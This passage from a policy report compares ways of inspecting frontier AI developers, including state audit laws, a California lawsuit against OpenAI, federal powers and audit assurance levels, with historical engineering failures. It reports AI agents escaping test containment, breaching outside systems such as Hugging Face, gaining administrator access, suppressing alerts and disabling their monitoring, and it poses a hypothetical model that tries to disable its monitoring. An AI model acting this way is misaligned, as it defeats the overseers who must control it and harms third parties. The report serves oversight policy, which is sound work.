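A published framework helps officials check a developer. In 1878 the Board of Trade had no rule on wind pressure, so Hutchinson had nothing to compare Bouch's design with. Under SB 53, California officials can at least compare a developer's conduct with its own promises. But they can't see most of that conduct, so the law relies much more on trust than on verification.

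Ziosi and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They say California needs to strengthen outside evaluation, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. In the meantime, the state must decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and which incident reports need attention first.

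One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports, and another has joined Anthropic. A member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. California gains from hiring someone who knows the law well, but the moves also show how few people work in this field, which makes the familiarity that Grabosky and Braithwaite described hard to avoid.

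### The Illinois audit

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it, making Illinois the first state to require safety audits of leading AI developers (Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the audit's result.

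Under the Illinois act, an auditor's contract for the next year may depend on what its report says, because the act doesn't stop a developer from replacing an auditor whose report it disliked. The act also sets no limit on how long an auditor may keep the same client. Gujarat's old system had such a limit, but it did not keep auditors honest. Illinois also lacks the repeat checks that Gujarat's reformed system added.

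The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor without notes or copies will find it hard to defend a critical finding if the developer disputes it. The act does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or test a model.

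The Illinois auditor has to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, and must assess the developer's internal controls. This resembles TÜV Rheinland's work at PIP. The auditor doesn't have to say whether the framework is adequate or the model is safe, so a developer with a vague framework may find it easier to pass.

The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information.

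The Illinois act guarantees the attorney general only the redacted version of the audit report, even on request. At the Longview mill, by contrast, private boiler inspectors had to send their reports to the state. Illinois could also require the full report without exposing trade secrets to the public, because the act already exempts unredacted audit reports from the state's freedom of information law.

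The act doesn't require a developer to correct faults that the auditor finds, and it doesn't let officials keep a model off the market. But a developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, and the attorney general can sue. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015 per cent of that revenue, whereas the EU could fine a company of similar size up to about €600 million.

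Developers may worry more about publicity than about the fine. A published audit could work like the workplace safety press releases that Johnson studied, as long as the developer hasn't redacted the embarrassing parts.

### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which address who is fit to audit AI. CIO Dive describes the two laws as a framework for independent evaluation and audits.

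SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", expert auditors that can assess the risks of an AI system. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result. Each organisation must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but need not cover what it found at a particular company. The law states that developers are not required to hire one.

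An earlier version of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to have their models certified. If a model certified by an approved body later hurt someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). Legislators dropped this provision, and under the final law an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the outcome. Removing the presumption probably means fewer audits. But PIP's implants had a valid certificate throughout the fraud, and such a presumption would have made it harder for patients to sue a company like PIP.

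AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with California law. Auditors may not check their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. They also may not assign someone to audit work that person was responsible for at the company in the previous 12 months. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining an audited company for a year after the audit. The final law does not, so an auditor can finish a lenient report and then start discussing a job with the company.

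The auditor gives the report to the audited company, not to the state. The report must list any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, which would help any officials who read it. The agency can investigate complaints about auditors and remove an auditor from the register after giving it time to correct the problem. Accountancy firms can mostly follow their profession's rules instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates them.

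California will therefore regulate auditors without requiring frontier developers to have an audit, while Illinois requires the audit but keeps no register of auditors.

Neither state provides public funding for audits, and examining AI agents is expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided for free, according to an article on a senator's office website (California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*). The model belonged to the same family as one involved in the attack. METR accepts no fees from developers, but it still depended on OpenAI for the means to investigate OpenAI. Illinois will collect fees from developers to run its law. It could collect more and pay the auditors itself, much as the central pool did in Gujarat.

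### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the complaint, and AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) gives its length as 31 pages. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the company OpenAI Group PBC and 100 others whom the state may identify later.

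The complaint focuses on the attack on Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure comes from OpenAI's own reports and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. Other alleged incidents involve software repositories, websites and government databases. The state also alleges that agents compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

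California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by making misleading statements about safety and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

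Both claims rest on law much older than SB 53, so the state does not have to prove that the incidents meet SB 53's narrow definitions. But a judge may doubt that an attack on one company harmed a considerable number of people, so the nuisance claim could depend on how the court treats harm that might have happened.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it gained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe

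80 × $2,500 = $200,000

which a company of OpenAI's size would hardly notice. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misled customer separately. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost it more than the penalties, because it could delay new products.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that California's lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. He added that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

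He has a point about fairness, since Anthropic's models also breached other organisations and this lawsuit does not name Anthropic. But a danger that every developer knows about is easier to foresee, which may help the state. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI's models had also accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack. That incident was a clear warning if OpenAI knew about it by July, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen if the company found out later.

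The lawsuit may discourage candour, because it relies on OpenAI's own disclosures. The state's count of more than 80 incidents comes from the company, and Bonta also cites its October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may decide to look less hard for such incidents or describe them more mildly. Tank owners who must report every bad inspection face the same temptation. Bonta responds that nobody knows the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not been transparent enough. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

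### Records a lawsuit can reach

California's attorney general can demand documents and testimony before suing, and his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. If the state sues, each side can make the other produce evidence before trial, in a stage called discovery. The state can then demand internal messages, test records and drafts of safety reports that are relevant to its claims, send the company written questions, and question current and former employees under oath.

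Discovery gives much broader access than anything SB 53 provides, and in some ways broader access than other outsiders have. Apollo Research needs OpenAI's approval to interview employees, and the AI Act's articles on access to models don't let EU officials interview staff. In discovery, OpenAI could object to a particular witness or document, but a judge would decide. If a document contains a trade secret, the judge usually restricts who may read it rather than excusing the company from producing it. Conversations with the company's lawyers generally remain confidential.

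A lawsuit also helps preserve evidence. A company that expects to be sued must keep the relevant records, and a court can penalise it for destroying them. OpenAI's duty should cover records showing when it learned of the June incident.

Official questioning has produced decisive evidence before. In the PIP case, France's highest civil court relied on what TÜV Rheinland's auditors had told criminal investigators about their own methods.

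Discovery is a poor substitute for routine inspection. The state must first suspect a breach, which usually means something has already gone wrong, and OpenAI can ask the judge to dismiss the claims or limit the demands. The process may take years, and if the two sides settle, most of the evidence may never become public. However, a settlement could require an outside monitor to check OpenAI's testing and report to the court or the state. That would give California continuing access to OpenAI, which the legislature has not provided for any AI developer.

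### The FTC and the Australian parliament

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is conducting an inquiry into AI developers. It can issue a civil investigative demand, which requires a company to hand over documents, answer written questions or give testimony. If the company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The FTC can also order companies to file special reports for a study of an industry, even if it does not suspect any of them of breaking the law.

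The FTC could ask for training records, but its main authority is over deceptive and unfair business practices. It is well placed to check whether a developer's public statements about safety match its internal records. It would have a harder time acting against a developer that was honest about taking a large risk. FTC investigations are normally confidential until the agency files a complaint or reaches a settlement, so the evidence it gathers may not help other regulators or the public for some time.

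Australian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses and demand documents, and parliament can punish people who refuse. Hearings are usually public, so voters and other governments immediately learn what witnesses say. Australia's parliament has held a hearing on the breach of a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

An Australian parliamentary committee can't easily enforce a summons against executives or engineers in California. It can question Australian officials and a company's local staff, who may know when someone discovered a breach but not how the developer trained or monitored the model. The committee also can't fine a developer for unsafe testing or order it to change its methods. Its main influence is on the laws that parliament passes afterwards.

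### Federal power over training records

No American agency has a standing right to inspect a frontier developer's training records. The Commerce Department's testing centre relies on voluntary agreements, and the White House Accord is also voluntary. The closest thing to a general power has been section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that let the president collect information from industry for national defence "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise".

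President Joe Biden used the act for this purpose in 2023 when he issued Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require ongoing reports from companies developing powerful AI models. The companies had to describe how they trained the models, how they protected the weights, and how the models performed in tests that simulated attacks. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written while the order was in force, says that Commerce began requiring reports by late January 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

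Another president could try again if the act is in force, but the legal basis is open to challenge. Commerce has mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence, and it last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. Critics of Biden's order said the act was about producing goods, not restricting them. According to the memorandum, their legal arguments are weak, although permanent reporting in peacetime was unusual. The power is also temporary, so a regulator could not safely base a permanent inspection programme on it. When the memorandum was written, the act was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it again.

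The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced AI systems would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a system without taking part. The fine for breaking these rules would be at least $1 million a day. The government could examine a model before the public used it, and a developer that refused would lose sales as well as paying the fine.

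Any bill that the outgoing Congress has not passed lapses when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. A federal law could also affect the states' own schemes. Under SB 315, Illinois can accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own, but only if those rules include independent audits that are at least roughly as strict. Congress could also override the state laws. If the federal law then contained no audits, developers would face less inspection than before.

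## What the cases share and what carries over to AI

Lawmakers who want public officials to inspect AI developers will probably look to other industries for a model. The table compares the earlier cases, counting private certifiers and outside assessors as inspectors.

| Case | What inspectors could see | Who paid them | What people knew before the failure | Who could stop the work | What they did |
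|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay Bridge, 1879 | The finished, painted bridge | Government | The maintenance man knew of loose tie bars | The Board of Trade until opening, then the railway | The Board approved the bridge |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Most of the plant, but not the nozzles while it ran | Government | NRC staff thought the nozzles probably leaked | The NRC | The NRC withheld a shutdown order |
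| Edenville, 2020 | The spillways and the surface of the dam | Government | FERC knew the spillways were too small | FERC until 2018, then Michigan | FERC pressed for repairs, then revoked the licence |
| Longview, 2026 | State inspectors saw other parts of the mill; a contractor measured the tank | Government; the mill paid the contractor | The mill knew the tank was unfit | The mill, or the state if it had known | The mill kept using the tank |
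| 737 MAX crashes, 2018–19 | Any document the FAA requested, but Boeing staff did much of the checking | Government and Boeing | After the first crash, the FAA knew of the fault | The FAA | The FAA issued instructions and let the aircraft fly |
| MAX 9 door plug, 2024 | The finished aircraft, with panels over the missing bolts | Government | Boeing had often failed to record removed parts | The FAA | The FAA approved the aircraft |
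| PIP implants, 2010 | The factory and records, on announced visits | PIP | PIP's managers knew of the fraud | TÜV Rheinland or the French regulator | TÜV renewed its approval |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | What OpenAI chose to show outside testers | Varied; METR took no fee | Unclear; California alleges a similar incident in June | OpenAI | OpenAI traced the attack a week after it ended |

### Whether regulators defer after finding a fault

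In three of these cases, a public regulator knew of or strongly suspected a serious fault but let the firm carry on for a while. The NRC let Davis-Besse run for seven more weeks. The FAA let the 737 MAX fly for over four months after the Lion Air crash. FERC tolerated missed deadlines at Edenville for years before it took decisive action.

Regulators deferred to firms in all three cases, which shows that they sometimes do so even when the danger is grave. The cases don't show how often this happens, because they are known for their failures. Suppose regulators find 1,000 serious faults, order immediate repairs for 900 and let the other 100 wait. If three of those 100 lead to disasters and none of the 900 do, inquiries will find deference behind every disaster, although regulators deferred only 10 per cent of the time.

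Many of the failures had other causes. Hutchinson did not know about the bad castings in the Tay Bridge, and the inspector who approved the MAX 9 could not see that its bolts were missing. Ignorance and deference can also occur together, as at Davis-Besse, where the NRC deferred to the company about the cracks and did not know about the more dangerous corrosion. If the NRC had enforced its original deadline, workers would probably have found the corrosion several weeks earlier.

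In other cases, the regulator lacked power. Washington's workplace safety agency said it had no legal authority to check whether tanks like the one at Longview were sound, and FERC lost its authority over Edenville when it revoked the licence. Solving these problems would have required a change in the law or a different sanction, not just firmer officials.

A regulator may also have a good reason to wait. The NRC gave the D.C. Cook plant 19 extra days because one of its reactors had been idle for part of the year, so its nozzles had presumably had less time to crack. FirstEnergy, by contrast, supported its request with photographs that the NRC's staff thought inadequate. Allowing a delay is discretion rather than deference if the firm has given evidence that waiting is safe. A record written at the time helps outsiders judge whether the firm did so.

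### Supervising the whole company

Some writers want AI regulators to work like bank supervisors. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills suggests that this approach might best manage the risks while allowing innovation. In his longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he describes supervision as combining wide discretion with powers to gather information. He acknowledges that supervisors are sometimes subject to limited oversight themselves, but says they are often effective.

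Bennett develops the idea in an essay on the web forum LessWrong. He argues that people focus too much on whether inspectors have desks inside the company, and that it matters more that inspectors have broad rights to information, monitor the company continuously and get to know it well. This fits the proposal in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses.

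In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and supervisors spend most of their time reading them. They also meet managers regularly and investigate some topics in depth. They usually start by looking at how the bank manages its own risks, and check the underlying data if the bank's account seems inadequate or misleading.

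A supervisor of AI developers could likewise begin by examining how a developer decides that a test is safe to run, then repeat any safety test with a surprising result. It might read models' reasoning and run tests on versions of the models without safeguards. It would rarely need to see the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

Continuous supervision has failed before. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics said that bank supervisors had studied each bank separately and missed the dangers from connections between banks. Supervisors now more often examine one issue at several banks at once. A similar review in the spring of 2026 of how AI developers contain their agents might have found weaknesses at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but only if the inspectors had recognised them. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse saw rust and did not understand what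 it meant.

### What different audits can establish

An audit can range from a few weeks of testing to years of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring safety failures | Gaps between documents and practice; anything hidden on purpose | $300,000–600,000 |
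| AAL-2, moderate | Months; training log samples, safety cases, staff interviews | Careless safety work; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, relevant staff and decisions | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
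| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments. AAL-4 would suit an arms-control treaty, where each side assumes the other may cheat.

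An audit that assumes honesty can easily miss deception like PIP's, but an auditor who carefully sampled the purchasing records, as at AAL-2, might have noticed that the approved gel was missing. The yearly audits in Illinois may not even reach AAL-1, because the law gives auditors no express right to test a model or interview staff.

An audit can also assess a model correctly but misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer whose main product is well controlled while its internal tools have broader permissions and weaker safeguards. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may also behave differently as part of an agent that uses many tools. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how managers make decisions.

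Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain from more auditing. However, they are unusually frank in their table about what audits miss. They also want a public body to approve auditing standards and discipline bad auditors, as one does in the United States for accountants who audit listed companies.

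### Public and private auditors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software and company accounts, to work out when a government should do the checking itself. It divides an audit into three steps, which are designing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies tended to do more of this work where possible harm was severe, risks were uncertain, checks were expensive and the information was sensitive. Private auditors did more where there were many routine products to check, such as radio devices.

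They recommend that governments take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors, under public oversight, could check company procedures and security and run standard tests.

Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a public body in a country like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff. They took the number of people who audit other industries and scaled it by revenue to the AI industry, which they put at $25 billion a year. Scaling from the 1,800 people who work on aviation gives 600 to 900 staff for AI, while scaling from the 40 who work on cybersecurity at nuclear plants gives 1,250 to 2,000. The estimates vary so widely partly because, as they acknowledge, revenue is a poor guide to how much auditing an industry needs. By this method, doubling the price of AI services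 would double the estimated number of inspectors, even if developers trained no more models.

The study describes who audits in each industry but does not measure how well they do it. It classes aviation as having heavy public involvement at every stage, yet Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX. A government can be formally responsible for an audit and still rely on the firm for most of its information.

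### Approval before training

Other proposals would require developers to get permission before training a powerful model. *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, suggested that suitable rules might include licences. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how approval could develop in stages.

At first a developer would only have to notify the government before a training run above 10^26 computing operations, the threshold California uses. Later it would submit a safety case for the run, covering the abilities it expected, its security and the tests it planned. Eventually the regulator could refuse permission, as regulators can for a rocket launch. The authorities would halt runs that broke the rules, and the finished model might also need their approval.

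An auditor could look for secret runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing. Inspectors could also visit to check the chips for tampering.

The threshold is based on computing power because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. A regulator would therefore be approving a plan. That could still be useful, as it would have been to review Bouch's drawings before the foundry cast the Tay Bridge's columns. Early approval also comes before the developer has spent most of the money. Belfield expects that training runs will soon cost billions of dollars, and stopping one halfway would leave expensive computers idle. The NRC faced similar pressure over the cost of an early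 shutdown at Davis-Besse.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine whether American courts would uphold an approval scheme for AI. They draw on the FAA's separate certificates for design and production, the staged review of new drugs, and the NRC's permits for building and operating reactors. They think that the constitutional right to free speech probably protects training algorithms but not model weights, and that courts would probably allow such a scheme. But Congress would have to pass a new law, and they warn that the usual procedures for making regulations may be too slow for AI.

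### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison point out that software is harder to detect than uranium, that AI changes faster, and that governments disagree more about its risks. Hatz replies that such differences can make a comparison useful, because they may show that a policy won't work for AI.

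Researchers have also tended to choose their precedents by intuition. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) used a more systematic search, scoring US federal agencies on five measures, such as expertise and enforcement against powerful companies. The Environmental Protection Agency scored highest by a wide margin, and financial regulators and the NRC also scored well. Some of the measures are crude, such as a count of restrictive words in regulations. The study recommends these agencies as subjects for research rather than as models to copy.

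The comparison with banks and reactors holds best on cost. Close supervision is expensive, so it makes sense only where an accident could do great harm and there are few firms to watch. A regulator that assigned 20 supervisors to each of six developers would need 120, far fewer than the FAA has for aviation. But the number of firms may grow. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and no regulator could supervise everyone who does.

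AI also has no agreed measure of safety. Engineers can estimate a reactor's yearly chance of core damage, and railway inspectors had a figure for wind pressure after the Tay Bridge disaster. Such a number does not guarantee that regulators will act, but at Davis-Besse GAO used one to show how far the NRC had departed from its own guidance. Without a comparable measure for AI, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a regulator has used reasonable discretion or deferred to the company.

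AI systems can also change quickly between inspections. Acid took years to eat through the steel at Davis-Besse, but a developer can give a model a new tool or relax a filter in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Software could monitor the conditions, while people return periodically to examine what changes more slowly, such as safety culture.

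Regulators usually approve aircraft and drugs at release, but approval at that point comes too late for some of the dangers of AI. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a developer may use a dangerous model internally without ever selling it. The inspection of the Forth Bridge during construction is a closer precedent, although a half-built bridge mainly endangers the people working on it.

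Trade secrets are a more familiar problem, since companies already show confidential records to financial auditors and possible buyers. AI weights need more protection than most records because anyone who steals a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Supervisors could examine the weights at the developer's offices instead of taking a copy. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model while protecting both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

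Government's lack of expertise may be harder to overcome. Stein and colleagues found that 70 to 90 per cent of the public staff who audit aviation and medical devices are technical specialists. They suggest that a regulator keep a list of accredited experts from universities and companies to call on. Many of these experts would have worked for the developers or hope to, which increases the risk of regulatory capture.

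### A failed test during training

Suppose a developer says in its published safety framework that it will stop training if a model tries to disable its own monitoring in a required test. The model fails the test with 60 days of training left. If the developer carries on and an employee tells the authorities, the law determines what happens next.

In the EU, the employee can use the AI Office's secure reporting tool. For access, the office could request the test records, but the developer might reply that the AI Act does not cover unreleased models. If the office allows 14 days for an answer, gets none, and allows 14 more after a formal decision, only 32 days of training will remain by the time it sees any documents. For detection, the office could test the model itself, but the Act's articles on model access don't let it interview the staff who ran the original test.

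If the Act applies, the Commission could decide fairly quickly. It could order the developer to reduce the risk, which might mean a pause, or impose interim measures if the danger was urgent and the developer had apparently broken the law. It could then make the developer's promises binding and fine the developer for breaking them. If the Act does not apply until release, the Commission may have no way to stop the run.

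The Illinois AI law would protect the employee if assessing or managing such risks was part of the job. From 2028, an auditor could see the test records, but the audit is yearly and might come after training had finished. The attorney general would receive only a redacted report. A failed test that hurt nobody might not count as an incident that the developer has to report within 72 hours.

In Illinois, the auditor has to check whether the developer followed the framework, so a violation would be easier to detect if the framework clearly required training to stop. A framework that only committed the developer to "review" the result would be much harder to break. The attorney general could sue over a clear breach, but the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. If idle computers cost the developer $2 million a day, pausing for even one day would cost more than the fine. The act does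 not require the developer to correct the fault afterwards, so follow-up would depend on the lawsuit or the next audit.

Under a voluntary agreement, an outside assessor might see a failure before any official did. METR, for example, can sample checkpoints and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It has the expertise to recognise a serious result and could raise it with the company immediately, but it can't order a pause and may be unable to publish the evidence. The US government's testing centre could ask for the records, but the developer could refuse. Neither METR nor the centre could insist on returning to check a repair.

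The people best placed to notice the failure in time therefore have no power to stop the run, while the EU has stronger powers but may learn of the failure too late or lack jurisdiction. A law could address this by requiring developers and their assessors to report such a failure immediately, and by letting the regulator order a short pause while it checks. Some pauses would be unnecessary because tests can be wrong. If the rule were agreed before training, the regulator would at least not have to justify the exact day it acted.

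### The case against intensive inspection

Close supervision makes regulatory capture more likely. Supervisors spend years with the same company, make many decisions in private and may hope to work there later. Wills suggests moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, and having other organisations review their work. These measures require a large pool of qualified people, which AI does not yet have. Less intensive regulation would reduce the contact that leads to capture, but it would leave the regulator more dependent on what the company chose to report.

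Delay does harm even when an inspection finds nothing wrong, and a useful AI model could face a wait like the one for medical devices in the EU. Belfield replies that a high computing threshold affects only a few companies, each of which does one or two frontier training runs a year. Approving those runs looks manageable, but a regulator that had to approve each of the constant smaller changes that Brundage and colleagues describe would quickly fall behind.

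Inspection can also give false assurance, as it did with the Tay Bridge and PIP's implants. Assurance levels would help by stating what an audit could not rule out, but many customers will read "audited" as "safe" whatever the level.

The other main objection is that safety rules may protect the largest developers from competition. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, called it suspicious that American developers want to slow frontier AI just as cheaper Chinese models threaten their business. Both accept that many of the safety concerns are sincere, and a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it.

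Whether inspection shuts out competitors depends largely on whom it covers. California's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom a $1 million audit would cost less than 0.2 per cent of revenue. The same audit could be too expensive for a new company with $5 million. A commentary from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, supports some form of licensing for frontier AI but calls for competition rules and legal liability alongside it. It also recommends that governments consult academics and civil society before settling the details, because the companies that would need licences are already prominent in the debate.
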